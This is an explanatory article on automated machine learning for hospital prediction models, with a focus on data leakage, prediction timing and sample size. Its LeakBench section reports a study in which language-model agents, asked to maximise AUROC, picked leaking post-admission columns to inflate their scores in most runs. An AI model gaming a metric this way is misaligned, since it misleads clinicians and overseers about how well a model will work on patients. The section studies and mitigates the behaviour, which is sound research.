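# Automated machine learning for clinical prediction from electronic health records

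## What automated machine learning does with hospital records

Automated machine learning (AutoML) software builds prediction models from a table of past cases. It tries many ways of preparing the data and learning from it, scores each attempt, and keeps the ones that score best. Hospitals and medical researchers run it on patient records to predict events such as death, sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or a return to hospital soon after discharge.

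### The records

An electronic health record (EHR) is a hospital's digital record of a patient. It contains diagnoses, laboratory results, drugs, vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure, and doctors' and nurses' notes, each with a time. EHRs were not designed for research. Gianfrancesco and Goldstein (2021), in *A narrative review on the validity of electronic health record-based research*, trace the modern EHR to billing, scheduling and clinical record keeping, and many of the EHR's faults follow from that origin.

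American hospitals enter diagnosis codes in order to get paid. A code usually means that the patient has the disease, but a missing code is much weaker evidence that the patient doesn't. Staff also sometimes enter a code for a disease that they only want to rule out. In one study that the review describes, only 46% of the patients whose codes pointed to an allergic drug reaction really had one. Adding software that read the free-text notes raised the figure to 86%. Another team judged fewer than half of the patient records in its study complete enough for research.

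The timing is just as uneven. A clinical trial measures everyone on a schedule, whereas a hospital measures potassium when a doctor wants to know it. Staff test sicker patients more often, and they often order a test because they already suspect something. This also complicated the hospital data in *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) examined how well common laboratory tests predicted three-year survival among all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals in one year. For 233 of 272 tests, whether the test was ordered was associated with survival, regardless of the result. For 174 tests, the study could also compare the results with the time of day, day of the week and frequency of the orders, and the timing predicted survival more accurately for 118 of them.

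A blood test at three in the morning often means that staff were worried about the patient. A model trained on electronic health records therefore learns partly about the patients and partly about the habits of the staff, which can differ between hospitals and change over time.

### From records to a prediction

A clinical prediction model uses the data a hospital holds on a patient at a given moment to estimate the probability of a later event. Doctors use this probability to decide whom to monitor, test or treat, and health systems use it to allocate limited services. *Automating Construction of Machine Learning Models With Clinical Big Data* (Luo, Stone and colleagues, 2017) describes programmes that offer early support to people with chronic illness but have room only for those at highest risk. The models used to select patients for such programmes can be poor. A typical model for asthma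 missed 75% of the patients who later needed hospital care, and 78% of the patients it classed as high-risk did not need hospital care in the following year.

As an example, an invented hospital has records of 2,000 admissions, of which 100 (5%) ended in death. Its doctors want to know, 24 hours after a patient arrives, how likely that patient is to die before discharge. The 24-hour mark is the prediction time, when the model must produce its estimate.

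The usual method is supervised learning, in which an algorithm learns from cases whose outcome the hospital already knows. An analyst makes a table with one row per admission. The columns, or features, include age, first sodium result and highest pulse so far, and one more column records the outcome, with 1 for death and 0 for survival. The algorithm looks for a rule that connects the features to the outcome. Logistic regression gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted values and converts the sum into a probability. A decision tree splits the patients with a series of questions, such as whether they are older than 75 or have a pulse above 110, and predicts a patient's risk from the share of deaths in the group where that patient ends up. A random forest averages the predictions of many such trees, each built from a slightly different sample of the data. The hospital can then apply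 the rule to a new patient's features to estimate the risk of death.

### What the software takes over

Building that rule requires many decisions. Luo and colleagues describe how an analyst makes them by hand. The analyst picks an algorithm, sets its hyperparameters, trains it, checks the accuracy, then changes something and starts again. Hyperparameters are the settings a person fixes before training, such as the number of trees in a forest; training finds the rest, such as the question at each branch. The analyst stops after running out of time, reaching a good score or being unable to improve further, which may take hundreds or thousands of rounds.

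Repeated measurements, like a patient's weight at each visit, also have to be reduced to a single value, such as the average or whether the weight rose over the past year. Clinicians usually propose these summaries and data scientists compute them. If the model performs poorly, they try others. Luo and colleagues wanted to automate this step too.

AutoML runs most of the loop without the analyst. The whole chain from raw table to prediction is called a pipeline, and one complete pipeline with all its settings is a candidate. The search space is the set of all candidates that the system may try. The division of labour usually looks like this:

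| Choice | Example | Who usually makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Adult admissions only | People |
| Outcome | Death before discharge | People |
| Prediction time | 24 hours after admission | People |
| Score to maximise | AUROC (explained below) | People |
| Summaries of repeated values | Highest pulse so far, or its trend | People, sometimes software |
| Missing values | Put in the median sodium | Software |
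| Scaling and feature selection | Drop columns that add nothing | Software |
| Learning algorithm | Logistic regression or random forest | Software |
| Hyperparameters | 200 trees or 1,000 | Software |

Work on *Pre-AF 13* (2026), a risk score for atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm), began with a larger model trained on 73 features from EHRs. A tool named LightAutoML filled in missing values, scaled the data, chose and tuned the algorithms, and combined a linear model with three methods built from decision trees. The researchers themselves chose how far ahead to predict, with one model looking 24 months ahead and the other covering the entire follow-up. *AutoPrognosis 2.0* (Imrie, Cebere and colleagues, 2022), a medical AutoML system, similarly has the clinician choose the patients and the outcome before the software starts.

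People decide what the model should predict before the software starts its search, and the search cannot correct a poor choice. For example, if the goal is to predict death but the hospital counts only deaths on the ward, and patients close to death often go home or to a hospice, the software will find the best available model of ward deaths instead of all deaths.

### Training, validation and test data

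A flexible enough algorithm can fit its training patients almost perfectly and still predict poorly for new ones, so analysts score a model on patients it did not learn from. The invented hospital might first set aside 400 admissions, 20 of which ended in death, as the test set. Analysts use these only once, to score the chosen model after the search is over. The search uses the other 1,600 admissions, 80 of which ended in death.

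The system trains each candidate on one part of the 1,600 admissions and scores it on another part, the validation data. It then ranks the candidates by these validation scores. A single split wastes data, and its score depends partly on chance, so most systems use cross-validation. *Auto-WEKA* (Thornton, Hutter and colleagues, 2012) gives the standard method, which is to divide the data into *k* equal parts, hold out each part in turn, train on the rest, and average the *k* scores. With *k* = 5, each part here has 320 admissions and 16 deaths, and each training run uses 1,280 admissions and 64 deaths. Every admission is used for validation exactly once. Each candidate requires five training runs, so a search over 200 candidates requires 1,000.

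With only sixteen deaths in that part, detecting one more or one fewer changes the share of deaths a candidate detects by about six percentage points. The winner is chosen for its validation score, so that score tends to overstate its performance, and a separate test set is necessary.

### Three ways to score a model

Most AutoML studies in medicine report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model gives a random patient with the outcome a higher risk than a random patient without it. Suppose that two patients who died had predicted risks of 30% and 10%, and three survivors had 20%, 5% and 2%. The 30% is higher than all three survivors' risks and the 10% is higher than two of them, so five of the six pairs of one death and one survivor are in the right order, and the AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing would average 0.5. The full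 invented hospital, with 100 deaths and 1,900 survivors, has 190,000 such pairs, and an AUROC of 0.80 means that the model orders 152,000 of them correctly.

Doctors on a ward work with a list of flagged patients, though, and a model with a good AUROC can still produce a poor list. Suppose 100 admissions end in death, and the hospital flags the 200 admissions with the highest predicted risks, which include 50 of those deaths. The precision, the share of flagged admissions that end in death, is 25%. The recall, the share of deaths that the list catches, is 50%. A shorter list usually has higher precision and lower recall. The AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall for every possible list length.

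Unlike the AUROC, the AUPRC depends on how common the outcome is. Random scores give an AUPRC of about 0.05 in the invented hospital and about 0.20 in an intensive care unit where 20% of patients die. The precision of the list of flagged patients also rises when the outcome is more common. The model above catches half of the deaths and wrongly flags 150 of 1,900 survivors, or 7.9%. With the same two rates among 2,000 intensive care admissions, 400 of them deaths, it would flag 200 deaths and about 126 survivors. Precision would rise from 25% to 61%, although the model would be no better than before.

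AUROC and AUPRC don't measure calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model gives 200 admissions a risk of death of about 10%, about 20 of them should end in death. If only 5 do, the model overstates the risk fourfold. Halving every predicted risk would not change either score, because the patients would still be ranked in the same order.

*Auto-MD-bench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared two models that AI agents wrote for the same diabetes dataset. The models had nearly the same AUROC, 0.670 and 0.671, but their predicted risks differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 0.6 percentage points in one and 15.4 in the other.

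### A short history

Researchers had long treated choosing a learning algorithm and tuning it as mostly separate problems. In 2012, Thornton and colleagues combined the two in Auto-WEKA, which treated the choice of algorithm as another hyperparameter and searched across all 39 classification algorithms in WEKA, a free machine learning package. It chose what to try next using Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and picks the most promising candidate. On 21 general-purpose datasets, it often beat the standard ways of choosing and tuning algorithms. Three years later, *Efficient and Robust Automated Machine Learning*, by Feurer, Klein and colleagues, introduced auto-sklearn, which used 15 classification algorithms with 110 hyperparameters in all. It started each search with settings that had worked on similar datasets among 140 the team had analysed in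 advance. It also combined many of the models from the search into an ensemble, whereas earlier systems had kept only the best one. Auto-sklearn won the first phase of an AutoML competition hosted by ChaLearn.

*AutoPrognosis* (Alaa and van der Schaar, 2018) adapted automated machine learning to medicine by adding steps that clinical work needs, such as a choice of methods for filling in missing values and calibrating risks. This gave 4,800 possible pipelines before any tuning. In five-fold cross-validation on ten groups of patients, with mostly heart-related outcomes, the full system had the highest AUROC or tied for it in every group. A Cox model, the standard regression method for survival data, did equally well in two of them. The data came from registries, pooled clinical studies and a volunteer biobank, rather than the raw records of one hospital. The newest systems drop the fixed menu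 of options. In *AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes and revises the modelling code itself. *Comparing manual vs. automated machine learning and deep learning models* describes a hybrid, in which OpenAI's o3 model wrote a program to predict death within a year of a hip fracture. The program called an older AutoML tool, and the researchers ran it unedited.

### Why hospitals want it, and why critics worry

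The case for automating machine learning rests mainly on a shortage of data scientists. Luo and colleagues cited an estimate that the United States would be short of more than 140,000 of them by 2018, and hospitals had to compete for them with much richer employers. A health system also needs many models for its different clinical activities, and a model that works in one system often performs poorly in another, so somebody has to rebuild it. Luo and colleagues put the share of hospitals using machine learning at 15%. By 2024, 71% of American hospitals reported using predictive models inside their EHR. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, but use has risen. Among independent hospitals the 2024 share was 37%, and these hospitals probably have the fewest data scientists to spare.

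In *Automated machine learning*, Waring and colleagues (2020) reviewed 101 papers and found that AutoML could match or beat human experts on certain tasks, often in less time. Its main weakness was that it struggled to work efficiently beyond small and medium-sized retrospective datasets, meaning records of patients whose outcomes were already known. The size limit matters little to a hospital with 2,000 admissions, but the reliance on retrospective data is a bigger problem because the hospital wants predictions for patients whose outcomes nobody knows yet. AutoML helps mostly with building a model, but Waring and colleagues noted that hospital staff often also lack the expertise to put one into service and fit it into clinical work.

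Critics usually worry less about whether the search works than about the steps users skip because it is easy. In the interviews for *Automated machine learning to foster AI development processes*, one AI expert complained of people who let a tool try ten models and take the best one, without carefully examining the data or whether the model suits its purpose. Even developers who like the tools give similar warnings. *Code-Free Automated Machine Learning for Referable Glaucoma Classification From Retinal Fundus Photographs* describes an eye-disease model built on Google's commercial platform without any programming. The paper still calls for proper study design, testing on outside data and preventing leakage, which is the use of information that would not be available when the model is in use. It also notes that the model is hard for others to reproduce because Google does not disclose the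 final network and may change the platform.

*Methodological Approaches to and Reported Performance of Applications of Automated Machine Learning*, a review of 13 studies that used AutoML to predict type 2 diabetes, found that the models separated higher-risk from lower-risk patients well. But most of the evidence came from local or retrospective data, and few of the studies tested their models on patients from other places.

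## Fixing the moment of prediction and excluding later information

A hospital's archive shows each past admission as it looked after the patient had gone home or died, but on the ward the model will have only a partly completed record. Before the automated search starts, developers have to reconstruct each past patient's record as it stood at the moment of prediction, because the search uses whatever table it receives, including any information recorded later.

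### Defining the task

The invented hospital makes its predictions 24 hours after admission. It excludes patients who died or went home before then, because they are no longer there to receive a prediction. Its 2,000 admissions are therefore those of patients still on a ward at the 24-hour mark.

Excluding patients whose stay ends before the prediction time can remove a large share of them. Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026), in *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, predicted death in hospital from MIMIC-IV, a public database of de-identified records from one Boston hospital. Their prediction time was 48 hours after admission to intensive care. Of 65,366 first stays by adults, only 31,142 lasted that long. Among the rest, 1,994 patients had died in the unit and 31,292 had left it and survived to go home. Mortality was 13.4% among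 the patients who remained and about 8.5% among those excluded, so the model is not meant for the excluded patients.

Excluding patients who stay less than 48 hours is valid only because the model makes its prediction at 48 hours. If it predicted at admission, nobody could apply this exclusion to new patients, because nobody knows then who will still be in the hospital two days later.

Unlike death, most outcomes are hard to define and date. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a commercial sepsis model from the EHR vendor Epic on 198,494 hospital visits, scoring the same predictions against three standard definitions of sepsis. The definitions yielded 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases, with AUROCs of 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94 respectively.

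The outcome also has to come from the right admission. *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies* (2026) traced the disease labels in a released set of chest X-rays back to the patients' diagnosis codes. All of a patient's labels came from whichever of their admissions was listed last in the file. As a result, only 36% of the X-rays had labels from their own admission, while 32% had labels from an earlier one and 32% from a later one. Automated model search cannot fix labels taken from the wrong admission.

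The next choice is the horizon, which is how far ahead the model predicts. "Death before discharge" covers two days for one patient and six weeks for another, whereas "death within seven days" covers the same period for every patient. The choice changes the results a good deal. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) examined the same Epic model at four American health systems. Alerts were correct 2% to 4% of the time if sepsis had to follow within four hours, and 13% to 26% of the time if it could follow at any later point in the stay.

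The last decision is which entries the model may read, and a single time stamp often isn't enough to make it. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, separate the time when staff collect a sample, the time when the laboratory produces the result, and the time when clinicians can see it. Hours may pass between them. Only the third time matters for a model that runs on the ward. For a patient admitted to the invented hospital at 09:00 on Monday, the prediction time is 09:00 on Tuesday, and the entries sort as follows:

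| Entry | When it reaches the record | Usable on Tuesday at 09:00? |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Monday 09:00 | Yes |
| Sodium from blood drawn Monday 10:00 | Monday 11:15 | Yes |
| Sodium from blood drawn Tuesday 08:30 | Tuesday 09:40 | No |
| Note about Monday evening, typed a day late | Tuesday 20:00 | No |
| Lowest sodium of the whole stay | Discharge | No |
| Length of stay | Discharge | No |
| Diagnosis codes for this admission | After discharge | No |
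| Diagnosis codes from last year's admission | Last year | Yes, if nobody has edited them since |

Corrected values can also leak later information. If the laboratory revises Monday's sodium result on Wednesday, the archive may keep only the revised number, but a model predicting on Monday should train on the original number that doctors saw.

### Why later entries predict so well

The bottom half of the table contains some of the best predictors of death in the archive. Laboratory values from a dying patient's last day are often extreme. Length of stay differs between those who die and those who recover; in the intensive care data that Uddin and colleagues used, longer stays were associated with more deaths. Diagnosis codes may come close to recording the outcome itself.

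Suppose the invented hospital's coders enter "encounter for palliative care" for 50 of the 100 admissions that ended in death and for 19 of the 1,900 that did not. A model using only this column would have an AUROC of about 0.75, and 72% of the patients it flagged would have died. On the ward, the column is empty for every patient at 24 hours, so the model would flag no one. It would also give every patient a 2.6% risk of death, the rate among the 1,931 admissions without the code (50 deaths), although the true average is 5%.

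The palliative care code is an example of leakage through the data's columns. Leakage can also occur when the same patient appears in both training and test data, or when software fits its preprocessing on all the data before splitting them. *bioLeak* (2026), which describes software for detecting leakage, distinguishes predictors that use future information, such as a later laboratory result, from columns that carry direct information about the outcome's definition. A billing code, procedure or drug that follows from the diagnosis belongs to the second group.

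Some leaks come from where each patient's record ends, even when every entry looks harmless. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* gives the example of a sepsis dataset that follows patients with sepsis from admission to onset, and patients without it for their entire stay. Time since admission and events that typically happen near discharge, such as coming off a ventilator, then help to identify the patients without sepsis. A fixed prediction time avoids this because every record is cut at the same hour.

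Records from the end of a stay can also reveal that a patient died. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) lists comfort-care orders, withdrawal of treatment and the laboratory patterns of dying patients as examples. The study evaluated its intensive care models on fixed windows as well as on the full stay, and used the 48-hour result as the main one.

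Information about the outcome is harder to exclude from free-text notes. According to *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026), discharge plans can appear in progress notes well before the formal discharge. Most earlier studies of discharge prediction filtered notes by time stamp, dropped discharge summaries or deleted explicit discharge terms. These rules catch the obvious cases but do not systematically find indirect hints of discharge.

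### Why an automated search makes the fault worse

An analyst who builds a model by hand might choose fifteen columns that make clinical sense and never use the palliative care code, but an automated search tries every column in the table. Greedy forward selection, for example, starts with no columns, tests each one, keeps the one that raises the validation score most, and repeats until no column helps. If one column among three hundred contains information from after the moment of prediction, this procedure is very good at finding it. The column values and validation scores it uses don't show when a nurse or coder typed the entry.

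Testing a model on held-out data does not expose leakage if those data come from the same archive and contain the same leaked column. *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning* (Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos, 2021) criticised a model that predicted who would develop high blood pressure within a year. Its developers had tested it on data from the following year, as textbooks advise, and it reached an AUROC of 0.87. But five of its six most important variables were common drugs for high blood pressure, so the model may largely have been finding people who already had the condition but had no diagnosis in their record.

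Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues conclude that no statistical method can detect leakage, and that researchers need to think through how each predictor relates to the outcome over time. The first claim is a little too strong, because a ranking of variables revealed the leakage in this model. However, the ranking was only useful because somebody recognised the drug names.

In one test on data from COVID-19 patients, a model that predicted admission to intensive care had an AUROC of 0.76 when its inputs included whether the patient was on a ventilator. Ventilation usually starts only after that admission, so the column leaked later information. Without it, the AUROC fell to 0.64 and the precision from 0.49 to 0.17.

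Other leaks are too small to arouse suspicion. Uddin and colleagues audited their own earlier model and found that one input was the total length of the intensive care stay. After they removed it, the AUROC fell from 0.853, a believable score for the task, to 0.834. They changed the scaling of some inputs at the same time, so the leak's exact share of the drop is unknown.

### Diagnosis codes from the same admission

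Using diagnosis codes from the same admission as predictors is a common mistake. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained three standard algorithms on 422,534 admissions in MIMIC-IV to predict death in hospital from these codes alone, without vital signs, laboratory results or drugs. On later admissions, the models reached AUROCs between 0.971 and 0.976, higher than those of published models that had used far more of the record.

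Among the most important codes in the logistic regression, cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, brain death by 113 and palliative care by 98. In another of the models, a superficial injury to the cornea ranked 17th in importance. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians document minor problems when a patient is fairly stable, so the code is a sign of survival. Deleting only the codes that sound fatal would have left this one in the data.

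Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 100 studies that had built prediction models on MIMIC-IV or its predecessor, taking the most cited per year first. Of these, 92 predicted something within the same admission, and 37 of those used that admission's codes as inputs, which the documentation of both databases warns against. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that the problem is at least as common in studies using private hospital data, but their review covered only these two databases.

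The present-on-admission flag, which coders attach to diagnoses the patient already had on arrival, only partly excludes later information. *Using structured pathology data to predict hospital-wide mortality at admission* relied on the flag to keep only diagnoses recognised at admission, and also excluded codes for palliative care and do-not-resuscitate orders. Ramadan and colleagues object that coders add the flag retrospectively, after assigning the codes. A tumour found by a scan on day four can therefore be flagged as present on admission, although a model making its prediction on day one could not have used it.

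Using the present-on-admission flag to filter diagnosis codes removes complications that arose during the stay, but a flagged code may still be unknown at the prediction time. Codes from earlier admissions are safer, unless someone changed them later in a dispute with an insurer. A problem list with a time stamp on every entry would also work, if the hospital keeps one.

### Orders that reveal what clinicians already suspect

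An entry can have a valid time stamp and still mislead. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture, a lactate test and antibiotics. These orders are in the record when the model runs, so using them is not leakage as Yang and colleagues define it. But if the model is supposed to warn the doctor, it is relying on the doctor's own suspicion.

Clinicians' orders carry a great deal of information. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (*Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, 2021) trained models on 42.9 million admissions using only clinician-initiated administrative data, without laboratory results or vital signs. With first-day charges, the models predicted in-hospital death with an AUROC of 0.89, close to that of published models that used the full record.

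Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how much this matters for the first version of the Epic sepsis model. They had 77,582 hospital stays, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. Kamran and colleagues scored the model on the highest risk it had given each patient up to a cut-off, and moved the cut-off earlier:

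| Predictions counted | AUROC | Alerts that were correct | Sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Also before any sepsis-related order | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is no better than guessing. Part of the fall is expected, because a model that predicts earlier has less data. Kamran and colleagues tested this with a simple model that ignored orders and used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. This loss of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for the Epic model, suggests that much of the Epic model's decline came from having earlier and thinner data, and the rest from its dependence on what clinicians had done. Whatever the cause, the decline makes the model less useful for early warning. *External validation of the Epic sepsis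 predictive model*, which covered two county emergency departments in 2023, found that the model's alerts had a median lead time of zero minutes.

The second version did much better. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 visits at four health systems, each of which had tuned the model on its own past patients. The AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria, and 0.80 to 0.90 for predictions made before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order. When the model was right, it preceded those orders by a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the site. It still produced many false alarms.

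Dutta and colleagues got less clear-cut results for the same version. With the most common definition of sepsis, counting only predictions made before cultures or antibiotics did not lower the AUROC. Counting only those before the first lactate order lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75, while the AUPRC rose from 0.24 to 0.38. The two scores probably moved in opposite directions because the cut-off changed which patients were compared and how common sepsis was among them. Yang and colleagues warn about this effect, so they do not accept the size of such a drop as a measure of how much a model relies on clinicians' judgement. They recommend choosing the cut-off in advance and repeating the analysis with other plausible ones.

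Whether to keep orders as inputs depends on how the hospital will use the model. If the hypothetical hospital wants to allocate intensive care beds on day two, a lactate order from hour six is a legitimate input. If it wants to find patients nobody is worried about yet, it should also score the model on admissions with no such order in the first 24 hours. That group may contain only 20 of the 100 deaths, so the score will be imprecise, but it will measure performance on the patients the hospital wants to find. Deleting the order columns would not remove all signs of staff concern from the data, because worried staff also measure pulse and blood pressure more often.

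### LeakBench

*LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) tests how often automated systems use leaked columns when nothing prevents them from doing so. It runs a set of automatic checks on systems that make their own modelling decisions, using three sources of data. Every task was to predict death in hospital.

- The first source is synthetic. Bao and colleagues generated admissions from several imaginary hospitals, about 8% of which ended in death, with prediction at admission. Length of stay, procedures and complications that arose during the stay depend on the outcome, so they leak by construction. The team set the strength of the leak to match its earlier study of real deaths.
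- The second is MIMIC-IV, with 430,731 adult admissions and 2.0% mortality. Prediction takes place 24 hours after admission. The earliest laboratory values, up to that point, are allowed, while values from the whole stay, length of stay and procedures leak.
- The third consists of standard summary sheets from 14 Chinese hospitals, covering 1.94 million admissions. Two hospitals had implausibly low recorded mortality, and without them 12 hospitals and 1.79 million admissions remain, with 0.52% mortality. The sheets have present-on-admission flags, and prediction takes place at admission.

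Greedy forward selection, which uses no language model, selected every leaking variable in the synthetic data in all 10 runs that maximised AUROC and all 10 that maximised AUPRC. The first leaking variable entered at step 2.8 on average under AUROC and step 2.6 under AUPRC, so switching the score gave no protection. AUPRC fell from about 0.47 to about 0.29 when Bao and colleagues refitted the same pipeline without the leaking variables.

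Forward selection also chose the invalid variables in MIMIC-IV, where the leaks raised the AUPRC by 0.38 but the AUROC by only 0.07. The invented hospital illustrates why the increases differ. Its model flags 200 admissions, of which 50 end in death. If the deaths are spread evenly through that list and a leaked column then moves all 50 to the top, the precision among the first 50 patients rises from 25% to 100%. The AUROC rises by only 0.02, because the change puts about 3,750 more of the 190,000 pairs in the right order. When an outcome is rare, a leak can therefore greatly change the order of the list that doctors see but have little effect on the AUROC, the measure that most studies report.

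Bao and colleagues then let language models make the decisions. Four small models running locally, each tested with two versions of the instructions, all selected leaking variables, although the largest selected fewer. For models accessed through a company's servers, the researchers compared four conditions. In the first, the agent was instructed to maximise AUROC, with no mention of time. The second added an explicit rule to predict at admission and use nothing later. The third added a warning that a checker would look for leakage, and the fourth gave the agent the checker's findings and let it revise. The table shows how many runs on the synthetic data used a leaking variable.

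| Model and month of the runs (2026) | No rule about time | Explicit admission-time rule | Rule and warning | Checker's feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, August | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-4o, August | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, September | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | not run | not run |
| GPT-6-astra, September | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | not run | not run |
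| Claude Fable 5.1, September | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | not run |

The two newer models from DeepSeek and OpenAI followed the rule in every run where it was given, and used later information in every run where it was not. Claude confirmed that the later columns raised the AUROC and then left them out without being told to, but it was tested in only three runs, in a chat window and with different tools from the others. An earlier Claude model had leaked in all four runs on a differently presented version of the task. Bao and colleagues do not attribute the improvement between August and September to better models, because the software around the models and the way of calling them also changed.

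A simple step for hospitals is to state the prediction time in the instructions, since one sentence doing so reduced the September models' leaks from ten to none. Relying on that sentence alone would be unwise, because ten runs without leaks are still compatible with a true leakage rate of up to 31%, and in August the same sentence barely affected one of the models.

On the real hospital sheets, Bao and colleagues used only local models because the records could not leave the hospitals' systems. One local model that wrote its own code reached an AUPRC of 0.28, which fell to 0.14 once they removed the invalid variables. A model they built by hand using only valid variables reached 0.12, so almost all of the local model's apparent advantage came from the invalid variables. The local model dropped those variables when told to predict at admission.

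Performance also varied by hospital, with an AUROC of 0.925 over all 12 together and 0.866 in the worst one. Bao and colleagues also left out each hospital in turn and looked at patients with diagnosis codes that did not appear in the other hospitals' data. The AUROC for these patients stayed between 0.84 and 0.96. It had dropped to about 0.5 for the corresponding group in the synthetic data because the team had designed that group to be unpredictable. Unfamiliar codes are therefore a reason to look more closely at a patient's prediction, but they don't prove that it is wrong.

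Bao and colleagues' main stated limitation is that no independent clinicians or statisticians have yet confirmed their rules, including their labels for when each variable becomes available. They have no raw logs of the August runs. The September runs do not repeat the last two conditions, and the company-hosted models were tested only on synthetic data, in which deaths are about four times as common as in the study used to set the strength of the leak. The numerical thresholds in their other checks, such as the one for calibration, are their own choices. They also decline to say that any agent meant to cheat. In the first condition, the agents followed their instructions, which were incomplete. These caveats affect the forward selection result least, since it involves no language model and came out the same way in every run.

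### Recording when each variable becomes available

Excluding later information starts with a list of every column and when its value becomes visible in the record. Ramadan and colleagues advise fixing the prediction time first, then using the time the EHR stored each entry rather than the time the entry describes. Clinicians and data warehouse staff have to help, because a time stamp's label often doesn't make its meaning clear. Ramadan and colleagues also want each published model to come with a short statement of where each class of variables came from and when it was available.

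Columns that somebody has calculated from other columns need one more rule, which Bao and colleagues built into their checker. Give each original column *j* an availability *A*(*j*) of 1 if its value is visible by the prediction time, and 0 if not. A derived column gets the minimum over all its sources:

*A*(derived) = min *A*(*j*), over every source column *j*

In the hypothetical hospital, the change in sodium over the first day comes from two results that doctors could see by hour 24, so its availability is min(1, 1) = 1 and the checker keeps it. A "severity index" that combines age, the highest pulse on day one and the number of procedures during the stay has availability min(1, 1, 0) = 0, so the checker removes it because the full procedure count is not known by hour 24. If a column's origin is unknown, the checker treats it as unavailable. Filters that search for suspicious column names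 are unreliable because a name is poor evidence of when the hospital filled the column.

After removing the flagged columns, the hospital should refit the same pipeline and compare the scores, preferably the AUPRC as well as the AUROC, to see how much of the old performance depended on later information. On LeakBench's synthetic data, removing the columns and refitting eliminated the leak in all ten runs and left a usable model with an AUPRC of about 0.28. Having a language model repair its own choices gave no extra benefit there.

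The rule cannot detect a false entry in the list of column sources or an error in how the hospital defined or dated the outcome. It also allows the lactate order that a worried doctor placed at hour six. A hospital can test the list by running the finished model on current patients without showing anyone the results, as Dutta and colleagues did at Mass General Brigham, where the model stored a new prediction every 15 minutes. These predictions cannot use values that do not exist yet, so a model that depended on such values will score worse on current patients than it did on archived records.

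## Checking whether the records are numerous and clean enough

A table that holds only what staff knew at the prediction time can still be too small or too inaccurate to support a model. AutoML software will usually return a model anyway, because some candidate always scores best. The hospital can check its data beforehand with a short calculation, a plot and a review of some patient files.

### Deaths matter more than rows

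The invented hospital has 2,000 admissions but only 100 deaths, and the small number of deaths limits what a model can learn. Suppose 30 of the 100 patients who died were confused on arrival, compared with 190 of the 1,900 who survived. The odds of death are then 3.9 times as high for confused patients, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.5 to 6.1. Adding records of 100 more deaths would narrow that interval to 2.8 to 5.4, while adding 10,000 more survivors would narrow it only to 2.5 to 5.9.

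*A comparison of regression models for static and dynamic prediction* (2024) calculated the sample size a 21-parameter model would need to predict catheter-related bloodstream infections. The model would need 7,027 catheter episodes if 3.14% of them led to infection, or 16,621 if 1.31% did. Both samples would contain about 220 infections.

Researchers long used a rule of thumb of ten events (here, deaths) per predictor. Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2020), in *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model*, trace the rule to simulations from the 1990s that tested the accuracy of a model's weights more than that of its predicted risks. They argue that the number of events needed also depends on how common the outcome is and how well the predictors predict it.

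They also count parameters instead of predictors. A parameter is one weight that the model estimates. Age needs one if risk rises with it in a straight line and at least two if risk follows a curve, and a tumour grade with three levels needs two. Every parameter that the analyst considers counts, including those that the final model leaves out, because each is another chance to fit a coincidence. An automated search that summarises 20 laboratory tests by their first, last, lowest and highest values already considers 80 parameters.

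### How many admissions a regression needs

An overfitted model gives risks that are too extreme, meaning too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. Riley and colleagues' criterion for keeping this small in a logistic regression is

*n* = *p* / ((*S* − 1) × ln(1 − *R*² / *S*))

- *n* is the number of admissions needed to build the model.
- *p* is the number of candidate parameters.
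- *S* is the expected shrinkage factor, the number by which the analyst would have to multiply the weights to stop the risks being too extreme for new patients. A value of 1 means no overfitting, and the usual target is 0.9.
- *R*² is the Cox-Snell *R*² that the model is likely to reach in new patients. It measures how much better the model fits than giving everyone the average risk.

The Cox-Snell *R*² cannot reach 1 for an outcome that either happens or doesn't. If a share *φ* of patients have the outcome, the maximum *R*² is 1 − (*φ*^*φ* × (1 − *φ*)^(1 − *φ*))², which is 0.328 when *φ* is 0.05. In an example on pre-eclampsia, a pregnancy complication that also affects about 5% of patients, Riley and colleagues cautiously assumed that the model would reach 15% of the maximum. The same assumption gives the invented hospital an *R*² of about 0.049.

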